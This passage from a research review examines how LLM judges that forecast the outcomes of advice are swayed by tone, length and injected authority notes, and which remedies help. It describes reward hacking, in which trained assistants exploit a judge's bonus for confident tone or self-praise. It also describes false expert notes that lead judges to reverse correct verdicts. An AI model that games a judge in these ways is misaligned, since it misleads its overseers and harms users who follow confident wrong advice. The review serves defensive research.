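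Chen, Xu and colleagues also found that the models' writing was too positive. Real customers often expressed strong anger or disappointment to customer service, while simulated customers stayed neutral or cheerful. This error could make forecasts too favourable. If the outcome is the borrower's satisfaction rather than the bank balance, a simulated borrower who has lost 600 dollars may still report a fairly good year. The bias cancels in a comparison between a confident recommendation and a hedged one as long as it is the same size after both.

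Some errors depend on the user rather than the advice. In Chen's study of the matchmaking service, for example, the simulation was too favourable mainly for customers who never bought. An error like this would raise the predicted outcomes for two answers to the same person, so it would mostly cancel when a judge compares them.

A third finding from OmniBehavior could matter more for tone. Real users differed from one another far more than any one of them varied over time, but simulated users differed from one another only slightly more than each varied over time. Real borrowers probably differ in how much persuasion they need, so a confident tone might persuade some of them, say 20 in every 100. If simulated borrowers all need about the same amount, that tone may persuade nearly all of them or almost none. The predicted effect of confidence could then be much too large or much too small.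 This is an inference, since the benchmark doesn't vary wording.

People also find it hard to predict other people's behaviour. Three human annotators scored 56.1 on a sample of the OmniBehavior tasks, where higher is better. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 on the full set.

A later paper by much the same team, *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the over-prediction comes from how models reason. The researchers trained small models on examples of reasoning that cover a fixed set of points, including the user's recent state of mind and whether the decision looks deliberate or random. Qwen3-8B's average score on the same benchmark rose from 30.8 to 41.4, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains were largest on yes-or-no actions, where models tend to predict "yes" too often, which the researchers report they did less after training. The test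 users were new to the model but came from the same platform and three-month period as the training users, so the improvement may not transfer to other settings.

The results for the untrained model are more relevant to judges that predict outcomes. Letting Qwen3-8B reason freely before it answered made no difference (30.8 with or without reasoning). According to Chen, Xu and colleagues, its reasoning was mostly general justifications and guesses. This counts somewhat against the view that predicting outcomes weakens the cues' influence, because a model's written prediction of what a user does may be no more accurate than its first guess.

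### Predicting the effect of persuasion

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions about persuasion more directly. One of its datasets has 2,366 records from a programme that prepares people to quit smoking. The programme introduced each activity with an appeal to authority, an appeal to what other people do, one of two other persuasive strategies, or no persuasion. Each record gives the effort a user then spent on the activity, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five open models predicted this effort from a description of the user and the strategy.

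Only one of the five models did better than simple rules such as predicting the average effort every time. People who made the same predictions also did worse than if they had always predicted the average. So most of the models, like the people, would have been more accurate if they had ignored the persuasion.

Albers and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, and they don't report the strategies separately, so their results don't show that models overrate authority. They also compared shorter prompts with longer ones that included the full text of the persuasive message. The longer prompts didn't generally improve the predictions, and the decisions a programme would learn from them tended to be slightly worse. Giving a simulator the exact wording of advice therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate of how people respond to it. The models were fairly small,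 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so a current judge may do better.

One written prediction in their appendix shows what an overly favourable forecast can look like. Llama-3.3-70B had to imagine a smoker who rated the importance of preparing to quit at 0, confidence at 3 and openness to a human coach's feedback at 6. The smoker then received a message from a coach and an activity, which was to picture a more active future self. The model predicted that all three ratings would rise, to 4, 5 and 7. Its reasoning listed ways the activity and the message could help and no way either might fail. One example can't establish a tendency, but the forecast resembles the invented year in which the borrower's savings pay for the car repair.

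Between 40 and 200 real records per strategy or activity were enough to beat every model and the human raters. A developer who needs follow rates for an outcome judge may therefore learn more from a small trial than from any number of simulated users.

### Do simulated users like confidence and length more than people do?

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using a profile that included the person's own account of their values and of how an AI should behave.

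On average, the simulated users valued the chatbots almost exactly as people did (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, though across only four chatbots). They were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite chatbot 40 per cent of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32 per cent of the time when it held its own conversations, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

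Kirk and colleagues found that length and confidence had similar effects on real and simulated users, with no significant difference in either. A chatbot's odds of ranking first rose by about 15 per cent for each additional 100 characters, and by about 7 per cent for each additional point, on a scale from 1 to 10, for taking clear positions instead of hedging. This is some evidence against simulated users being more easily swayed by confidence than real ones, and so against one source of carry-over.

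But the study measured which chatbot people liked, not whether they followed its advice or what happened next. The answers varied in length and confidence because different models wrote them, so some of the effect may come from better content.

### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts about research ideas with the results of carrying them out. Reviewers first scored ideas written by experts or generated by a language model. Forty-three expert researchers then each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers scored the results. The table gives the average changes in score, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises them.

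| Measure | Change for the language model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 | 1.83 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness is the measure most like an outcome forecast, because a reviewer who has only the written idea must guess whether it will work. Reviewers of the written ideas scored the language model's higher, at 6.00 to 4.83. After execution, the language model's ideas scored lower, at 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference isn't statistically significant.

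The order changed because the reviewers' error depended on where the idea came from. They were nearly right about the experts' ideas and far too favourable about the language model's. If they had overrated every idea by 1.88 points, the language model's ideas would still have been ahead afterwards. In the notation above, the change in order came from $h(a)$, not $g$. A stricter standard for finished work can't easily explain it, since that should have lowered both groups' scores by similar amounts.

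The study doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because the language model's ideas differed from the experts' in substance as well as style. Some of them may have sounded sensible but had practical problems that nobody could see until they tried them. The reviewers were people, so the size of the error for a language-model judge is unknown.

These ideas would make a good test of carry-over. Researchers could ask a judge to predict each idea's score after execution, first from the original text and then from a version reworded to sound more or less confident. Each idea has already been carried out and scored, so the wording can't affect whether anyone follows it, and a fair judge would give both versions the same forecast. This would be simpler than the full experiment on advice, which also needs data on how often real people follow the advice.

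## Can the cues be kept out of the forecast?

A simulator can't react to the word "Undoubtedly" if it never reads it. The most direct remedy for carry-over therefore splits the forecast between separate calls to a model. A summariser reduces the advice to a list of actions. The simulator reads only this list and the user's circumstances, and predicts how much better or worse off someone would be after carrying out the actions. Another call reads the original advice and predicts how many users will follow it. If ignoring the advice counts as 0, the forecast is

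$$\hat F(a) = \hat f(a)\,\hat V(m(a), x)$$

where $m(a)$ is the list of actions, $x$ the user's circumstances, $\hat f$ the predicted follow rate and $\hat V$ the predicted gain from following the advice. As long as both versions in a matched pair produce the same list, tone can't affect $\hat V$, which is what the independence condition of Liang and colleagues requires.

### Hiding the wording

The confident and the hedged version of the wrong loan advice both reduce to "Keep the loan until it ends." If the user has stated both interest rates, the simulator predicts that following either version loses 600 dollars. If 80 per cent of users follow the confident version and 60 per cent follow the hedged one, the forecasts are average losses of 480 and 360 dollars, and both are correct.

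The call that predicts the follow rate still uses the advice's tone and may overestimate its effect. Suppose it predicts that 95 per cent of users follow confident advice, when 80 per cent do. The forecast for confident right advice rises from 480 to 570 dollars, but the forecast for confident wrong advice falls from −480 to −570 dollars. Because the mistake only enlarges the predicted gains and losses, training an assistant on these forecasts would still strongly reward right answers.

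Much depends on whether the summariser keeps false claims. Suppose the assistant writes "Keep the loan, because lenders charge 8 per cent for early repayment", although this loan has no such fee. A summariser might reduce this to "Keep the loan to avoid the 8 per cent fee." The simulator would then calculate that keeping the loan is 200 dollars better than repaying it. If 80 per cent of users follow the advice, it would forecast an average gain of 160 dollars, but the average user would actually lose 480. Summarising also removes any invented citation, which might have made a sceptical judge doubt the fee.

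A developer can reduce this risk by having the summariser list what the user does separately from any factual claims. The simulator would ignore those claims unless the user's own documents confirm them.

A summariser can also remove too much. "Repay it, but ring the lender first to ask about a fee" sounds like a hedge, but the phone call is an action. If the loan carries an 8 per cent fee, a user who rings will find out and keep the loan, while one who repays at once ends up 200 dollars worse off, so a summary that omits the call leads to the wrong forecast.

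Experience with rewriting suggests that such errors will happen. Zhou and colleagues filtered the rewritten pairs in their benchmark, but when people checked 100 of the remaining pairs, they found that rewriting had changed which answer was better in 3 of them. A summariser has a harder task, because it has to discard most of the text and decide what counts as an action.

The method requires at least two extra calls for every answer. It also discards wording as evidence, which is useful when the facts are missing and the assistant's confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones. A developer could restore that evidence by measuring how often this assistant's confident and hedged answers are right and giving the simulator those rates. That would at least make the weight given to confidence explicit, and the developer could update it as the assistant changes.

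### Training the judge

A developer can instead leave the wording in and train the judge to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary pairs of a better and a worse answer. They then had GPT-4o write more bad answers that looked plausible but contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a cue such as tone, length or formatting. GPT-4o also checked that the good answer was still the best, and the researchers removed the 11.9 per cent of new examples that failed this check.

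Judges that write out their verdicts first imitated 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each bias. They then trained with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for each verdict that agreed with the label. Reward models learned from a formula that compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once. Training raises

$$\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the good answer, $s^-$ that of the ordinary bad answer, $\tilde s_i$ those of the bad answers with a cue, and $\tau$ a constant, here 0.5. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to "repay the loan", 0 to a plain "keep the loan" and 1.5 to "undoubtedly, keep the loan". The fraction is 0.72. Without the confident answer it would be 0.98, and training would have almost nothing to correct.

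The table compares this training with ordinary training on the original pairs. JudgeBench is a general test for judges, and all figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
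| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
| | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 |

Bias-aware training reduced sensitivity by 50 to 70 per cent. It lowered accuracy on unaltered answers by 1 to 2.6 points and on JudgeBench by 2.6 to 4 points. On three other general tests, the judge that writes verdicts lost up to 2.5 points, while the reward models gained slightly.

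The trained judges are more accurate with the cues than without them, which is suspicious. A judge that ignored the cues would do about equally well on both. In the new training examples a prominent cue always belonged to a bad answer, so the judges may have learned that confidence is a sign of error. JudgeBiasBench can't detect this mistake because it also puts the cue on the worse answer. (Part of the gain may come from the filter, which kept rewritten pairs that a strong judge gets right. But every untrained judge did worse with the cues, despite the same filter.)

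A judge that over-corrects for confidence would forecast too low an outcome when confident advice is right. An assistant trained on its forecasts would learn to hedge even when it is right. If hedging lowers the share of borrowers who follow the advice "repay the loan" from 80 to 60 per cent, it costs the average borrower 120 dollars. Training the judge on all four versions of each recommendation (right and confident, right and hedged, wrong and confident, wrong and hedged) should prevent this, because tone would then be unrelated to whether the advice is right.

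A milder option is to train on the same new examples but keep the ordinary training formula, which uses one bad answer at a time. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with the Qwen reward model as a comparison, its bias sensitivity fell to 14.4 per cent, nearly as low as with the new formula. Accuracy was only 1.8 points higher with the cues than without them, and the JudgeBench score rose to 63.1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the examples, and the new formula may account for much of the over-correction.

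Adding more bias-aware examples doesn't help much. The judge that writes verdicts was trained on one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones. When Zhou and colleagues added enough bias-aware pairs to match the number of ordinary ones, the judge's sensitivity was 11.9 per cent instead of 10.8, and its score on another general test fell from 60.7 to 53.2.

### Warning the judge, or asking it to look again

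Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that require no training. In bias-aware prompting, the prompt warns the judge about a particular cue before it decides. In self-debiasing, the judge decides first, then examines its verdict for signs of the bias and decides again. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the judges' accuracy when the wrong answer carried the cue.

| Judge | Citation: warning | Citation: self-debiasing | Tone: warning | Tone: self-debiasing | Formatting: warning | Formatting: self-debiasing |
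|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +11.8 | +5.6 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +11.6 | +11.2 | +3.6 | +3.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +23.8 | +14.6 | +3.6 | +3.4 | −0.4 | +4.4 |

Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias in the full study. In the citation test, it corrected 28 of Claude Opus's 106 errors, while a warning against invented citations corrected 62. As with the Wakefield paper, Claude typically identified the false claim on review but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

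Developers won't always know which cue to name, so Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias." This general request raised accuracy by 2 points against invented citations and by 0.8 against padding, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 when the prompt named the bias. Yin and colleagues conclude that the general request works nearly as well as naming the bias, but that overstates its effect on these cues, where Claude needed help. Listing and defining all seven biases worked much better than the general request, adding 5.6 and 3.8 points.

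A specialised detector was less reliable. Yin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier researchers had trained to find four other biases. The detector helped all three judges resist invented citations, but it made them worse in five of the six tests with tone or formatting and made no difference in the sixth.

These tests have the same weakness as JudgeBiasBench, in that the cue is always on the wrong answer. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing didn't overturn Claude's correct verdicts in the citation test, but a judge that had started penalizing all citations would also have scored well. Before relying on a warning, a developer would want to know how it affects verdicts on right answers with genuine sources.

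For an outcome forecast, the warning should tell the model to let tone affect only the predicted follow rate, rather than to ignore tone altogether. A warning adds only a few words to the prompt, while self-debiasing needs extra calls to the model for every answer. Those calls take much more computation when a training method scores eight answers to each question.

### Giving the judge evidence

A judge that can open the loan agreement can check whether there is a fee. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could query databases, open files, run code or search the web. The researchers added a false note to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite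 verdict to the judge's own.

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and marked the task a success with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it made the same checks and found the same records, but then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the task a failure with 0.70 confidence.

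Over five sets of tasks, the results were as follows.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts reversed by the note | Accuracy if only correct verdicts are challenged | Accuracy if all verdicts are challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

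The most accurate judge was also the easiest to mislead. The share of correct verdicts reversed varied even more between tasks, from 3 per cent for Sonnet on software repairs to 77 per cent for Qwen on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Even a note that began "I only skimmed this quickly" reversed 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note.

The note is an authority cue outside the work under review, so the rates don't measure how far an assistant could sway a judge by sounding confident, and they probably overstate it. When Brown and colleagues put the note inside the record of the agent's work, where an assistant's own words would appear, it had about half the effect. Also, an assistant that oversells its advice pushes the judge towards approval, and on four of the five sets of tasks, notes favouring approval did less damage than notes claiming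 failure.

One of their experiments does test confidence. Sonnet had to mark which errors from a fixed list appeared in a failed piece of work, after reading a note that claimed all of them did. When the note said "definitely", Sonnet marked 62 per cent of the errors it had left unmarked without the note. The figure was 41 per cent for "likely" and 22 per cent for "possibly". Changing "possibly" to "definitely" nearly tripled the effect, even though Sonnet could check the claim for itself.

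More investigation doesn't reliably help. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps, while the other two changed them slightly less often. Hard cases may need more steps and also be easier to get wrong. A panel of models compared the runs with and without the note. It classed 75 per cent of Opus's harmful reversals and 67 per cent of Sonnet's as cases like the database one, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

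Brown and colleagues tried four fixes with Sonnet. The best was a one-sentence warning that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that the judge should rely on the evidence. It cut harmful reversals, in which a note changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, from 18 to 5 per cent, but also cut the rate at which notes corrected Sonnet's mistakes from 30 to 12 per cent. Sonnet is right in about 75 of 100 cases, so notes that always contradicted it would make about 14 correct verdicts wrong and correct about 8 wrong ones. With the warning, those numbers would fall to about 4 and 3. Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for each criterion left harmful reversals at 16 per cent.

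If judges override evidence they have found, a developer should prevent it. Once the judge has read the two interest rates and the terms of the loan, ordinary code can calculate the 600 dollars and put that number straight into the forecast. The judge can still misread the agreement, but it can't override the calculated number to agree with a confident recommendation. This method doesn't extend to advice about leaving a job for a start-up, because a tool might find the company's accounts but can't look up what will happen next year.

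### Tests on verdicts and tests on forecasts

The results for bias-aware training, warnings, self-debiasing and tools all come from tests in which judges evaluated answers or finished work rather than predicted outcomes. Judges chose between two answers in the studies by Zhou et al. and Yin et al., and assessed finished work in the study by Brown et al. A judge that stops choosing confident wrong answers may still predict a slightly better year after confident advice, because it can change its forecast by 180 dollars without changing which answer it prefers.

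Researchers have tested remedies on forecasts, but those tests address other errors. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about general optimism, not tone. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight training improved users' results, but the assistants they compared also differed in truthfulness, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of tone.

The argument for hiding the wording is the strongest, because the simulator can't use wording it isn't given. The loan figures illustrate the method but don't measure how often a summariser fails. That would be fairly easy to measure by summarising both versions of many matched pairs and counting how often the lists differ.

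### What a small leftover bonus does in training

None of the tested remedies eliminated the judges' sensitivity to the cues. Whether the remaining sensitivity matters depends on how easily an assistant can exploit it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an assistant raises its score without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form.

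Tone has an advantage because the assistant already varies it. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to the reward for a confident tone and 0.30 for finding out whether the loan has an early-repayment fee. The assistant sounds confident in half of its answers, but checks for a fee in only 1 of 100. In a simple model of training, the speed at which a feature spreads at first is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

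where $p$ is the share of answers that have the feature and $\Delta$ is what it adds to the reward. This gives 0.0125 for tone and about 0.003 for the fee check. The assistant therefore learns the tone about four times as fast, although the fee check is worth six times as much.

GRPO makes the difference larger. In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one checks for a fee is about 8 per cent, so the assistant learns nothing about fees from most groups. But over 99 per cent of groups contain both confident and hedged answers. When those answers are otherwise equal, GRPO's rescaling turns the 0.05 bonus into a full-sized reward.

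Training usually also penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting behaviour, which limits the effect of a bonus. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of a confident answer by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the odds rise twelvefold and the share of confident answers goes from 50 to 92 per cent. With enough training, the fee check would become almost universal too. Until then, the assistant gives mostly confident advice that is hardly better than before, and borrowers who receive the wrong advice follow it more often.

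Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on a judge's scores and added a bonus of 0.5 to every answer that contained a chosen cue. They also recorded the judge's score without the bonus, so they could see when the model began optimizing for the cue rather than the judge's score. The table shows the six combinations of cue and task, out of eight tested, in which this happened.

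| Task | Rewarded cue | Training step at which the cue took over | Odds ratio of cue and success early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
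| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the cue was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the more often a cue coincided with success, the sooner the assistant exploited it. If confident answers are right more often, as GPT-4o's were, an assistant may discover a bonus for confidence early. The correlation that partly justifies a judge's preference for confidence would then also make that preference easier to exploit. This is an inference from six runs, none of which rewarded confidence.

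Cues that are harder to produce spread more slowly, and a confident tone is surely among the easier ones. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each cue, it produced the required format 66 per cent of the time and every other cue at least 95 per cent of the time. In training, raising the share of high-scoring answers with the required format from 20 to 30 per cent took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

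The assistants trained with the bonus gave worse answers. On a test of following instructions, ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On health questions, the score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Some of these assistants did as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that compares answers there is biased toward the same cues. The bonus of 0.5 is also much larger than 0.05, so these runs show what kind of damage to expect but not how much a slight bias would cause.

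### When one remedy feeds another cue

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly. Their result partly supports the worry about leftover bias and partly counts against it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on the scores of a strong reward model. Without any correction, training did not change the assistant's stated confidence. When they added a penalty for long answers, the following changes appeared.

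| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that blocking length redirected the training towards confidence, which the reward model also scores highly. Some of the effect could have a simpler cause, since an assistant under pressure to be brief will cut hedges first. Either way, correcting for one cue strengthened another, and the assistant became more confident as it became less accurate.

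Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a remedy that works from one that shifts the bias to another cue, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with identical test scores in which training leads to four different results, because the assistants start from different behaviour. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

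One of the 30 is their own earlier work, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). They found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models, and proposed a correction that needs little labelled data. In the later paper, Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected models to choose the best of several answers. The chosen answers were better for four of the five models and worse for the fifth.

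The proof also applies to the matched pairs that would measure carry-over in an outcome judge. These pairs can show that the judge adds 180 dollars for a confident tone and that a remedy removes this addition, but not what an assistant will learn from the corrected judge. If a summariser hides the tone, for example, training will favour whatever still reaches the judge, such as a false claim about a fee written as part of an action.

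Lamparth and colleagues recommend taking at least two different starting models and either training each briefly on the corrected scores or using the scores to choose the best of several answers. The developer then measures the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting answers. In the loan example, code can calculate what each recommendation is worth. If training raises the average forecast by 200 dollars but the calculated gain by only 20, the assistant has probably found something that the summariser fails to remove.
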